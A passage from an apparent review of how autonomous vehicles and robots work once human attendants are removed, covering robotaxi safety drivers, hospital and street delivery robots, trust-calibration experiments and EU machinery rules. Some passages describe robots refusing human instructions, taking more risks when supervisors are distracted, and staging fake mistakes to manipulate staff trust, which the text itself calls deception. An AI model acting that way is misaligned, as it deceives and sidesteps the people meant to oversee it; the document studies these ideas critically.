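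### Nuro and Tesla empty the driver's seat

A week after California announced the freeway ban, Nuro, which makes the driving software for Uber's planned robotaxis, said it had begun tests without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had tested the vehicles, electric SUVs built by Lucid, with a person behind the wheel since December 2025. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro also ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas, including encounters with pedestrians. The driverless tests on public roads cover Palo Alto and three neighbouring cities. Electrek reported in May, when the DMV granted Nuro's permit, that it allows speeds of up to 45 mph, day or night.

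Uber employees will be the first to ride in the Lucid robotaxi, and the companies expect to open the service to the public in early 2027. A screen in the car explains unexpected stops, such as waiting for pedestrians, and passengers can contact support or ask the car to pull over, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). Passengers therefore have a little of the supervisor's authority but no duty to watch the road. They could use it if the car seemed lost, but it is no substitute for a brake pedal, since a car can cause harm while pulling over, as it did when it dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco.

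In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that Tesla also seemed to have removed its supervisors in Austin, Texas, and to be running the fleet fully autonomously. Passers-by can see that a seat is empty but not whether somebody is watching through the cameras, just as residents of Seoul could not see the attendants hiding near delivery robots.

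Remote operators make crash records harder to interpret. A record that lists only an empty driver's seat makes the software look worse than it is if a remote operator took control and hit a fence, and better than it is if the operator prevented a collision. A useful crash report would state whether a remote person was watching, whether that person had control, and when they last sent a command.

### Comparing crash rates

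Waymo's safety figures suggest that cars without an on-board supervisor can crash less often than human drivers. Potter reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, over miles driven with no one at the wheel. If the 95% figure is right, Waymo's cars have five serious crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had. A safety driver who prevented half of those five would prevent two or three more crashes, a worthwhile gain but far smaller than the 95 the software had already avoided.

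These are the company's own figures, and their validity depends on whether the human drivers it chose for comparison used similar roads at similar times. They also leave out incidents without a crash, such as the one involving three cars in the construction closure. Waymo's good crash record is therefore compatible with California's ban, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still be unacceptably dangerous to road crews.

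More importantly for the question of supervision, the figures compare driverless cars with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars when they have a safety driver. Crash rates with and without safety drivers would be a poor basis for judging the effect of supervision, because companies choose where to use each kind of operation. Nuro has removed operators from its cars in a few Bay Area cities but kept them in Houston. Waymo now has specialists in its cars on freeways but not on city streets. In both cases, differences between the roads could explain a difference in crash rates.

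Companies tend to remove safety drivers once the software has improved, so driverless cars may have fewer crashes than supervised ones even if the drivers were preventing some. Crash records from supervised driving also make the software look safer than it is, because they leave out the crashes that drivers prevented by taking over in time. Engineers can estimate what those drivers prevented by simulating what the car would have done without each takeover, but the estimate depends on how well they simulate other road users.

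A fairer test would use one version of the software on the same streets in the same months, and assign safety drivers to cars at random. If cars with safety drivers had one serious crash per million miles and cars without them had 1.2, a company would need about 430 million miles under each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If removing the safety driver doubled the crash rate, about 24 million miles each would be enough. Large fleets could manage the smaller distance, but they would have to pay thousands of safety drivers to ride in cars already permitted to operate without them.

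## Observations of unattended robots in hospitals, warehouses and streets

Researchers who follow robots through an ordinary working day mostly see small problems, rather than the rare and serious failures that crash investigators study. A nurse may carry a blood sample herself because she expects the robot to get lost, or a stranger may clear snow from in front of a robot's wheels. These events seldom enter a company's records, but they show how people treat a robot they work around and do not control.

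### One robot on different wards

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot and found that some units welcomed it while others resisted it. The robot, Aethon's TUG, is a box-like machine that finds its own way along corridors and into lifts and alerts staff when it arrives. According to *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a worker on the post-natal ward called it "my buddy", while staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying.

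Staff on the medical wards complained that the robot interrupted them, cluttered busy corridors and gave them too little in return. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the research, Boinot writes that the post-natal ward had fewer emergencies and less multitasking. It also had a worker who did not have to transport patients and was always there to load linen onto the robot.

Because the wards used the same kind of robot, its reliability probably doesn't explain the difference. But workload, layout and help with loading all varied together, so the study can't show which mattered most. If it was the help, the oncology ward might have accepted the robot if the hospital had assigned someone to meet it, though this would have used some of the labour the robot was meant to save.

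A robot that arrives at a bad moment may take more time from a nurse with several urgent jobs than its delivery saves, so resisting it may not be disuse. Remote supervision would not solve this. The Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* reports that Aethon monitors its robots remotely, but a remote monitor who can see that a robot is waiting may not know that everyone on the ward is busy with an emergency.

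### Sabotage in a Danish basement

People who have to share space with a robot do not always benefit from it. In 2016 a Danish hospital installed mobile robots to pull heavy carts through its basement for the kitchen staff. Four years later, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup interviewed 26 employees and observed two of the robots for *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (2021).

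Some of the hospital's staff had stopped relying on the robots, while others expected too much of them. Eight of the 16 kitchen staff were doing jobs meant for the robots because they felt the robots were unreliable. A tablet showed them where each robot was but not what it was doing. The robots stopped whenever a person or object came too close, and one that met a box in the corridor might stand there until its battery ran down. Other employees left boxes in the way because they did not realise the robots would have trouble with them.

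The porters gained nothing from the robots, which held them up in the narrow corridors. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. When a cart failed to arrive, the kitchen staff couldn't tell whether the robot had broken down or a porter had stopped it. They distrusted their colleagues as well as the robots, and more reliable software would not have changed that. An attendant walking with the robot would probably have discouraged the sabotage.

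Tornbjerg and Kanstrup conclude that the kitchen staff had become caretakers for machines meant to do some of their work. The hospital had marked robot lanes at the corridor junctions but had not piloted the robots, which might have revealed the conflict with the porters. Introducing the robots this way comes close to what Parasuraman and Riley call automation abuse.

Eight in 16 is not a rate of disuse, because the researchers found their interviewees through other interviewees and counted people instead of trips. Someone who pulled one cart a month counts the same as someone who pulled one every day. The researchers also did not record how often the robots finished a job, so it is unclear whether the eight were rejecting useful help or had judged the robots correctly.

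### The hospital robot that carried candy

A more recent hospital robot, Moxi, stopped working unattended and was later withdrawn. MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington State, introduced the wheeled robot in 2023. It has one arm, which it uses to open doors and call lifts. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that the group had 14 of them at the peak. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital, said that Moxi often got lost and had trouble with the lifts, and that it eventually needed a handler to go round with it, so the hospital had in effect put the supervisor back.

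Lapkin and her colleagues would not give Moxi blood samples, because if one reached the laboratory too late, they would have to draw blood again from a critically ill patient. One nurse said they used the robot to send candy to other floors more often than for anything else. This looks like disuse, but it is also a good example of what Lee and See call specific trust, because the nurses used the robot for loads that could safely arrive late.

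They could also send small items between floors through the hospitals' existing pneumatic tubes. Even a robot that delivers nearly every blood sample isn't worth using for that job if the tube is faster and loses fewer. Andrea Thomaz, who runs Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, replied that Moxi is for bulkier loads and trips with several stops.

Good Samaritan dropped the robot in July 2024, and Tacoma General, another hospital in the group, did so in August 2025. A spokesperson said the robot's use did not justify its cost, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. Low use could mean that nurses distrusted the robot or that they did not need it. Better navigation might win back nurses who distrusted it, but would do little for those who could already send items by pneumatic tube.

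Moxi's critics and its manufacturer, Diligent, both have reasons to exaggerate. The robot arrived during contract negotiations, when nurses were asking for extra colleagues to cover their breaks, and their union later published a mock obituary for it. A researcher found that all 19 Reddit users who described working with Moxi disliked it, but people with a complaint are more likely to post. Diligent says that its robots have completed more than 1.3 million tasks, but not how many of those tasks needed a handler, and it kept its own engineers on site at MultiCare for an extended period. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi. Five confirmed that they still did, and the others did not reply.

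Nobody reported an injury, but in one incident at Tacoma General, Moxi followed a nurse into a lift and wedged her into a corner. She had no control over the robot, so she had to ride to its floor, wait for it to leave and then go back to her own.

### When the robot refuses to take over

The nurses could see why Moxi was in trouble, but people are more confused when a robot refuses to do something without giving a reason. *The Role of Rejection within the Trust Calibration Process*, an Australian defence study by Nguyen, Fidock and Ditchburn, examined cases in which a robot vehicle rejected a driver's attempt to hand back control too early, for example before they were clear of an obstacle.

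Eleven participants each spent about 40 minutes in a simulator, monitoring a vehicle while they searched for dropped supplies. A hidden researcher was actually driving the vehicle. It ran into trouble at 12 places on the route, where participants had to decide whether to take over. In interviews afterwards, they said they had learned the vehicle's limits by trial and error. One participant worked out that it refused control near sharp bends and began to wait for a straight road. Most wanted the error message to give a reason.

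People who met many refusals early on kept manual control longer and were still guessing at the vehicle's abilities late in the session. Nguyen and colleagues think the refusals lowered participants' trust. Or people who were worse at reading the road may have handed over control at the wrong moments, and so been refused more often. The study had 11 participants, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

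These participants were supervisors and got a response every time they tried to hand over. The Danish kitchen staff saw only a dot on a tablet and had to learn the robots' limits when carts did not arrive.

### Strangers who do the attendant's work

On the street, passers-by take over some of the attendant's old work. In *Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova (2025) watched Starship's delivery robots in Tallinn, Estonia, for four days in December 2021 and saw passers-by help a robot five times. Three times they freed a robot from snow, once they moved an electric scooter out of its way, and once they pressed the button at a crossing. Heavy snow covered the streets on two of the four days, so the count is a poor guide to a normal week. She did not count how often robots got stuck and nobody helped.

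Many people enjoyed helping the robots and called them cute. Others objected online to giving a company "free labor", and one wondered whether the request for help came from the robot or from a badly paid remote worker. The second guess was close, because Starship's remote staff can trigger the robot's spoken request. When they do, a paid worker is asking the public for unpaid help, whereas robotaxi companies pay their remote staff to get a stuck car moving.

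Helping a robot takes a passer-by only a few seconds, so the unpaid work matters less than the lack of training. Someone who lifts a robot back onto the pavement may cause it to lose track of its position, because its wheels have left the ground. A driver who stops to let a robot cross may find that the robot is also waiting. Starship employees told Dobrosovestnova that they design the robots not to need help, and would rather send one on a route five minutes longer than have it depend on someone pressing a button.

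Passers-by help even less with failures that don't stop the robot. One employee described a robot that lost the flag that makes it easier to see during a day when it travelled about 30 kilometres. The company found out only when the robot came back in the evening. Presumably many people had passed it, but they had no reason to know that a flag was missing and no obvious way to report it. An attendant would have noticed at once. Starship has since written software to detect a broken flag, but an attendant could also notice faults that nobody has anticipated.

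One employee informally estimated that customers are about 1% of the people who interact with the robots. The company hears little from the rest, although they see most of what the robots do.

### People whose workplace is the pavement

Most of the help people give street robots is less visible than rescuing one from snow. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, recorded about 12 hours of video of Starship robots in two English towns. A window cleaner stopped work and stood aside for a robot. When it slowed down in the gap, the cleaner told it to hurry up and tapped it with a foot. A restaurant worker putting traffic cones round an open basement hatch pulled a trolley out of a robot's way and placed the next cone only after the robot had gone, which briefly delayed a safety measure meant for everyone else.

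The videos also show a pedestrian who was walking behind a robot and nearly tripped when it braked for no visible reason. This is the closest the street studies come to showing misuse. Cameras record disuse fairly well because people do something visible, such as pushing a robot or carrying the load themselves. Misuse is harder to see because someone who wrongly assumes that a robot will behave sensibly looks like any other pedestrian until the robot does something like brake suddenly.

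Pelikan and colleagues warn that people who make room for a robot have not necessarily accepted it. The window cleaner had little choice, and a company that recorded the encounter as a smooth trip would be crediting the robot with work the cleaner did.

Street workers in Seoul had learned a good deal about the robots there. Cheon and Shin met a cargo driver who moved his cart at lunchtime because he knew two robots would come past, and a security guard who pointed out that the robots' "eyes" could not see sideways, which made corners a problem. Passing pedestrians mostly called the robots cute. The guard's trust was probably better calibrated than that of most pedestrians, but acting on what he knew was not part of his job.

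Shop staff had more formal duties and less freedom. If they were slow to open a robot's lid, the app beeped until they did, and sometimes the company rang them. Some shops stopped taking robot orders at the busiest times because an unattended robot needs help from staff, who may have no time to give it. The oncology ward disliked the TUG for much the same reason. Other owners kept the service mainly for publicity, so the number of participating shops is a poor measure of how many find the robots useful.

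Stockholm's delivery robots lack the hidden attendants that the Seoul robots had, so they may show how much work then falls to shops and street workers. In 2025 Stockholm became the first Swedish city with a fleet of unaccompanied delivery robots, according to *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026). The two-year study has no results yet on how the robots perform, but it has already raised the question of who is liable if an illegally placed shop sign causes a collision. Starship and the Swedish Transport Agency, which grants Starship's permit, are both partners in the research, so both have an interest in its findings.

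### Humanoids in showrooms and factories

Shipments of humanoid robots quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms in October, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). The growth in shipments is therefore weak evidence that people are working beside unattended humanoids.

A demonstration is also a poor guide to routine work. In July, humanoids picked and sorted objects for visitors to a conference in Shanghai. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) contrasts this with separating two pieces of fabric in a garment factory, where too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it. An exhibitor can choose the objects and keep an engineer nearby, but a factory robot has to handle whatever cloth arrives for a whole shift, and somebody has to deal with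 each piece it drops.

Car makers are bringing in humanoids too, although experts quoted in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) doubt that they will deliver the promised gains in efficiency. Those gains could depend on how many attendants the robots need. In a hypothetical factory where a humanoid works half as fast as a person, four humanoids do the work of two people. The factory saves one job if the four share one attendant, but none if they need two. It would therefore be tempted to withdraw attendants before the robots are ready, and leave the workers at the next station to free a jammed machine.

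Injury records from warehouses and factories can reveal harm that an observer is unlikely to see in a few days, but they are easy to misread. If a warehouse replaces half of its 100 workers with robots and its injuries fall from ten a year to six, fewer people get hurt, but the risk to each remaining worker rises from 10% to 12%. The robots may not have hit anyone, since workers can also injure themselves trying to keep up with a faster machine. To find out what an attendant was preventing, an employer would have to log how many hours each robot ran with and without one, and how often somebody else had to step in.

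## Tests of design measures that replace supervision

An attendant who walks beside a robot keeps it away from unsuitable work, notices trouble, decides when to step in, and can stop it. A company that removes the attendant has to give these jobs to managers, co-workers or software, or leave them undone. Researchers have tested some of these substitutes, but usually with a supervisor still in place.

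### Choosing suitable tasks

When no attendant can turn a robot back at an icy kerb, somebody has to decide in advance where it should go and what it should do there. Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, advise designers to ask what a robot should do, and to what extent, as well as what it can do. In their framework, designers choose a level of autonomy on a ten-point scale based on the task and surroundings. They then check whether that level suits the people involved (their workload, situation awareness and trust) and the robot (its reliability and how clearly it shows what it is doing).

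How much autonomy a robot should have depends largely on how serious its errors would be. Beer and colleagues contrast a robot that misjudges an obstacle with one that chooses the wrong medicine for a patient. They cite a questionnaire in which older adults wanted a person to decide which medicine they should take, but did not feel the same about less critical jobs such as delivering it. A hospital that followed this reasoning might let a robot carry linen alone, require a nurse to check any medicine it delivers, and never let it choose the medicine.

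How often a robot fails also depends on its surroundings. Beer and colleagues cite a study of failure records from 15 mobile robots, in which robots in the field failed about ten times as often as research robots. A manager who chooses tasks based on laboratory results could therefore badly underestimate how often the robot will need rescuing.

The framework synthesizes earlier research, so it can't show that managers who use it make better choices. It also focuses on one person and one robot, so it offers little guidance on passers-by. A company could test the framework by asking several managers to rate the same tasks independently, then comparing their ratings with later failures.

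Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, also recommend that teams agree beforehand on when a robot's autonomy should change. Under their plan, a slow rover could map an empty building alone, but an unreliable drone near civilians would have to hand control to a person, which works only if someone is ready to take over.

### Noticing trouble

A robot can take over part of the supervisor's monitoring by predicting how well it will perform and reporting that prediction to someone. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested this with 155 online participants in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a small map and could switch at any time between driving it manually and letting it drive itself. The task ended if the robot fell into a crater, and debris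 knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself.

Before each task, the software simulated the trip 100 times. Each trip earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost one for each move. The software weighed the good results against the bad and reported its confidence in words, from "very bad" to "very good". The formula in the paper can never give a rating below "fair", so the software presumably used a different version. Some participants saw these reports, while others saw randomly chosen ones. Everyone also did some tasks with no report.

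The reports led people to choose a more suitable level of autonomy, driving more by hand after a bad report and leaving more to the robot after a good one. People failed less often with accurate reports than with none. Their trust in the robot rose slightly, but not significantly. Feedback on a robot's confidence had a similar effect on Desai's drivers.

The reports had a modest benefit. Participants also gave up on more tasks when they had a report, so they avoided some failures only by leaving tasks unfinished. Conlon and colleagues call the effect on results moderate, but the association calculated from their figures is about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.36 for having a robot that drove well.

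More worryingly, people tended to follow the robot's confidence reports whether or not they were accurate, so such reports may just give people something else to over-rely on. The simulated robot also based its predictions on an accurate map. Real robots often fail because their software has misread the scene, as Uber's did in Tempe, and a prediction based on the same misreading would be wrong but reported with high confidence.

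Somebody also has to act on the report. Conlon's participants had the controls in front of them, but most co-workers don't. A company could send low ratings to a remote assistant before the robot sets off, which would give the assistant some of the preparation time that Bainbridge thought operators needed.

### Deciding when to ask for help

A robot that asks for help too often wastes people's time, and one that asks too rarely fails when someone could have helped. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, designed a robot whose requests depend on how much its supervisor seems to trust it. A simulated arm on wheels collected objects from grocery shelves while a person watched on a screen. For each object, the robot could try alone or ask the person to do it with a joystick, and the person could interrupt if the robot seemed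 likely to fail. The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked for help and 0 when the person interrupted, and lost 4 points when the robot failed.

The model describes the situation with three variables, each with two values. The supervisor's trust is high or low, the latest experience with the robot was good or bad, and the next object is easy or hard (an obstacle blocks the way to a hard one). The software can observe the experience and the object but has to estimate the trust. It stores the probability *b* that trust is high and updates it after each object:

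new *b* = *b* × (chance that high trust stays high) + (1 − *b*) × (chance that low trust becomes high)

The researchers estimated these chances from 33 people, who each supervised the robot for 71 objects. For hard objects, the estimates were:

| What the robot did | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded alone | 100% | 64% |
| Failed alone | 67% | 12% |
| Asked for help | 100% | 13% |

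Supervisors let the robot continue with a hard object 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. The robot succeeded in 75% of its uninterrupted attempts at hard objects. A success gained 3 points and a failure lost 4, so these attempts earned an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points each.

Suppose that *b* is 0.80 and the next object is hard:

1. The chance that the supervisor lets the robot carry on is 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.43, or about 0.84.
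2. Trying alone is worth 0.84 × 1.25 = 1.05 points on average. Asking is worth 1 point, so the robot tries.
3. The robot fails, and *b* falls to 0.80 × 0.67 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.56.
4. At the next hard object, trying alone is worth only 0.89 points, so the robot asks for help.
5. Asking raises *b* to 0.62. After three more requests with hard objects, *b* is about 0.75 and the robot tries alone again.

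The full model also accounts for how each choice affects later trust, but this makes almost no difference. The robot still tries alone once *b* passes about 0.73, which is also where trying becomes better than asking if only one object is considered.

The robot asked for help at step 4 because the supervisor was more likely to interrupt than at step 2, although the robot was no more likely to fail. If nobody could interrupt, trying alone would always be worth 1.25 points and the robot would never ask. Designers would therefore have to change the scoring before using this method in a robot without a supervisor. For example, if a failure lost the robot more than 5 points instead of 4, it would do better to ask for help with every hard object.

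Mangalindan and colleagues tested the method on 18 other people, who each worked with the trust-aware robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other, and people trusted the trust-aware robot more. But the experiment can't show that estimating trust helped, because a robot that asked for help with some of the hard objects without estimating trust might have done as well.

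The difference in scores is also larger than the model can explain. By the model's figures, a robot that never asks should average about 76 points, and no robot could average more than about 79, so luck probably widened the gap. It is also uncertain whether asking for help builds trust, because the estimated 13% chance that it turns low trust into high has an error of 17 percentage points.

The researchers excluded eight of the 59 people in the two experiments for reasons such as not paying attention or constantly checking their phones. The exclusions made the data cleaner but removed the supervisors who most resembled the operator in Tempe.

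### Taking workload into account

A later model also estimates the supervisor's engagement in a second task, which is the closest it comes to estimating workload. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised the same kind of robot while keeping a cursor on a moving ball, and their performance with the ball served as the measure of engagement.

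People absorbed in the ball task interrupted the robot less. According to the fitted model, a supervisor with trust of 7 out of 10 lets the robot try a hard object about 87% of the time when their engagement with the ball task is 8 out of 10, but 57% when it is 4. The robot therefore asks for help with hard objects whenever engagement is below 5. As engagement rises above 5, the robot needs less trust from the supervisor before it tries alone.

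This may improve the team's score, but the robot takes more chances when the supervisor is less likely to catch a failure. In a hospital, the same rule could lead a robot to attempt a difficult delivery when the nurses are too busy to notice a mistake. A safer rule would have the robot wait, or choose an easier job, until someone was free.

Only five people took part in the test. Their median score was 65.75 with the new robot and 57 with one that always tried the task alone, and they interrupted the new robot 16 times and the other 23 times. This doesn't show that the new robot took up less of their time, because answering its requests for help also took time, and each request left one fewer attempt to interrupt.

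Both models base their estimates of trust on a supervisor who watches the robot. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, estimate trust from the commands a person sends, which would suit a remote assistant better. Sixteen students played a simulated rescue game with two robots that could refuse an instruction if it conflicted with their own plans. In one version, the robots' tendency to refuse depended on the trust each student had reported after practising. In the other, the software kept updating its trust estimate, and the robots acted to restore trust when it was low, for instance by explaining their decisions.

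With the second version, the students prevented a gas explosion in nearly every game, significantly more often than with the first, and sent fewer commands. All 16 preferred it, though two wanted people to keep a manual override. The game favoured robots that refused instructions, because only the robots could detect the gas. A robot that misread the situation but explained itself well could have persuaded people to let it ignore a correct instruction.

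### Keeping trust sufficient

Li and Zhang's robots try to keep trust high. Webb and Hunt argue that a team should aim for trust that is sufficient for the task at hand, which may mean lowering it. They describe three possible responses when trust and the task don't match:

- The robot can build or repair trust.
- It can dampen trust, for instance by warning that a job may be beyond its abilities.
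- The team can lower the amount of trust that the task requires by giving a person more control.

Software would choose between these during a mission by estimating people's trust in the robot from signs such as how often they give it work, where they look, and how closely their movements match the robot's.

Webb and Hunt outline an untested system, and the evidence for some of the signs is weak. In their own experiment, 22 people each worked with two mobile robots, and changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. But people may also match a robot's movements because the space is narrow, so relying on this sign could easily produce wrong estimates of their trust.

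Whether a robot should lower trust on purpose depends on how it does so. If it truthfully warns that its camera can't detect thin cables, it gives people information they would want. The warning may work without lowering their general trust in the robot, since Conlon's participants took over more after a bad report although the reports hardly affected their trust. But if the robot stages a mistake, such as dropping an empty box to keep staff alert, it deceives them, and staff who learn of the trick may ignore a real mistake.

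A manager can approve such methods for the company, but that isn't consent from the nurse whose trust the software is meant to change, and the nurse may find it hard to refuse an employer. Passers-by have no chance to agree. A defensible policy would be to give the public only true information, and to use staged tests or monitor heart rate and gaze only with staff who have agreed and can withdraw without penalty. The same objections apply to raising trust, for example with an apology that fixes nothing, and companies have more to gain from raising trust than from lowering it.

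*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) modelled five people and five robots working for the equivalent of about 33 hours. The simulated people ended up trusting the least reliable robots the most, which seems to strengthen the case for dampening trust.

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start | Trust at end | Change | Tasks completed successfully |
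|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 | 64% |
| "Optimal" settings | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 | 57% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 | 51% |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 | 51% |
| Unreliable robots | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 | 33% |

People trusted the unreliable robots most at the end because Kalluri had set those people's initial trust at 70, compared with 20 for the people who worked with the most reliable robots. But trust grew most with the most reliable robots and least with the least reliable.

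Kalluri also chose how much each success and failure would change trust, so the simulation can't show that real staff would keep trusting a robot that fails at most of its work. The simulation reproduced four of the eight correlations Kalluri took from a meta-analysis of real experiments, and Kalluri had already used that meta-analysis to set some of the model's values.

### Stopping the robot

Of the four jobs, the law sets detailed requirements only for stopping. The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. It does not require a permanent operator for autonomous mobile machines, but where relevant it requires a "supervisory function", which it defines as remote surveillance that need not be permanent. The supervisor must be able to stop and start the machine remotely or move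 it to a safe position, and must receive a warning when intervention is needed. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The Regulation also requires these machines to work in a protected enclosure or to detect people and obstacles that could create a risk. Losing a wireless connection must not create a hazard. Most machinery needs an emergency stop, unless one would not reduce the risk.

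These rules allow something close to Baemin's arrangement and have the same weakness. A robot can warn a supervisor only about trouble it detects.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that both the Regulation and the EU's AI Act could apply to a machine with an AI system that detects people. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which EUROGIP reports came into force on 27 July 2026, changed how they fit together by moving the Regulation to a different section of an annex to the Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the law's explanation that applying both might lead to overlaps. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, describes the move as a way to resolve manufacturers' double obligations.

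Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), adds that the EU intends to maintain an equivalent level of protection for health and safety. Until the EU publishes harmonised standards, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards.

Remote stopping also depends on cybersecurity, because an intruder who blocks the stop command prevents the supervisor from stopping the robots. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked the EU to postpone those provisions until December 2027 to give them more time to adapt.

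Current standards distinguish an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires both. Its 2025 revision also covers limits on force and pressure where a robot may touch a person. ISO 3691-4 sets requirements for detecting people in the path of driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots.

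A protective stop matters most where a remote person would be too slow. The distance a robot needs to stop is roughly:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

In an invented example, a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. If its sensor triggers the brakes in 0.3 seconds, the robot stops in 1.2 metres. If a remote assistant needs two seconds to see the danger and send the command, the robot travels 3.75 metres before stopping. Even an attentive assistant is therefore a poor substitute for a good sensor when a child steps out in front of the robot.

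Engineers can test whether a robot stops when its sensor detects a dummy or when its connection fails, but these tests don't show whether a bystander would find the stop button and feel entitled to press it. When Moxi wedged a nurse into the corner of a lift, the button would have helped her only if she could reach it. Making a robot easy to stop also makes it easy to sabotage, as Danish porters showed by switching off their hospital's robots.

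Stopping isn't always safe either, and not only on railway crossings. A walking robot could fall on someone if its power is cut.

### A worked example: robot inspection with a human check

Suppose a robot inspects circuit boards and a person then checks its work. This is a trust-sensitive task because nobody else will look at the boards before they reach customers. In the circuit-board experiment, people who saw the robot's marks missed about 34% of the defects it had overlooked, while people working alone missed about 15%. If the robot overlooks 50 of every 1,000 defects, about 17 of those would reach customers when the person sees the robot's marks, and seven or eight when the person works alone.

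A company could try to close this gap in several ways.

| Measure | What changes | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | The person inspects before seeing the robot's marks | In part: the experiment included people who worked alone without marks |
| Individual accountability | A named person has to justify the result | Yes, with other automation, but not in the circuit-board experiment |
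| Seeded defects | The robot leaves some planted defects unmarked | Not in the circuit-board experiment |

For an independent check, the inspector marks each board without seeing the robot's marks, and software then compares the two sets. This shouldn't slow the search much, because people in the experiment took about as long with the robot's marks as without them. But people working alone found only about 80% of the defects, so someone would then have to recheck roughly 190 of the robot's 950 correct marks, along with any false alarms. This should probably not be the inspector, who may favour their own answers over the robot's, as most of Dzindolet's students did with a computer's.

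An independent check might still protect less than the solo results suggest. People who worked alone had no robot to rely on, but an inspector who knows that a robot is checking the same boards may pay less attention, even without seeing the robot's marks.

Accountability has some experimental support. Beer and colleagues describe a study in which Skitka and colleagues told some people they would be evaluated on their performance and have to justify it. These people noticed more of an automated system's errors than people who expected no evaluation. Accountability may help less in circuit board inspection, where the inspectors paired with the robot already felt as responsible as those working alone. It is also unfair to blame an inspector for a defect that hardly anyone could have seen.

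Planted defects would give the company a fairer measure. A manager digitally adds defects to some of the images and programs the robot to leave them unmarked. The inspector knows that some defects are planted but not which ones. Airport security software similarly inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images. Unlike a robot's staged mistakes, planted defects give staff no reason to ignore real defects, because the inspector should report both.

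Planting defects should keep inspectors used to finding them. It could also help explain the circuit-board result. If inspectors given planted defects still did worse than people working alone, the robot's presence would be a more likely cause than the rarity of unmarked defects.

Seeding also lets a manager estimate how many defects nobody caught. Suppose an inspector finds 66 of 80 planted defects, or 82.5%, and 33 real defects that the robot overlooked. If the real ones were equally hard to spot, there were about 33 ÷ 0.825 = 40 of them, and the inspector missed about seven. With only 80 planted defects, the true number missed could plausibly be from four to 12.

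The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted defects are easier to see than the real defects the robot misses. A manager can't know in advance what those missed defects look like, but independent checks will find some of them, and the manager can plant copies in the next round.
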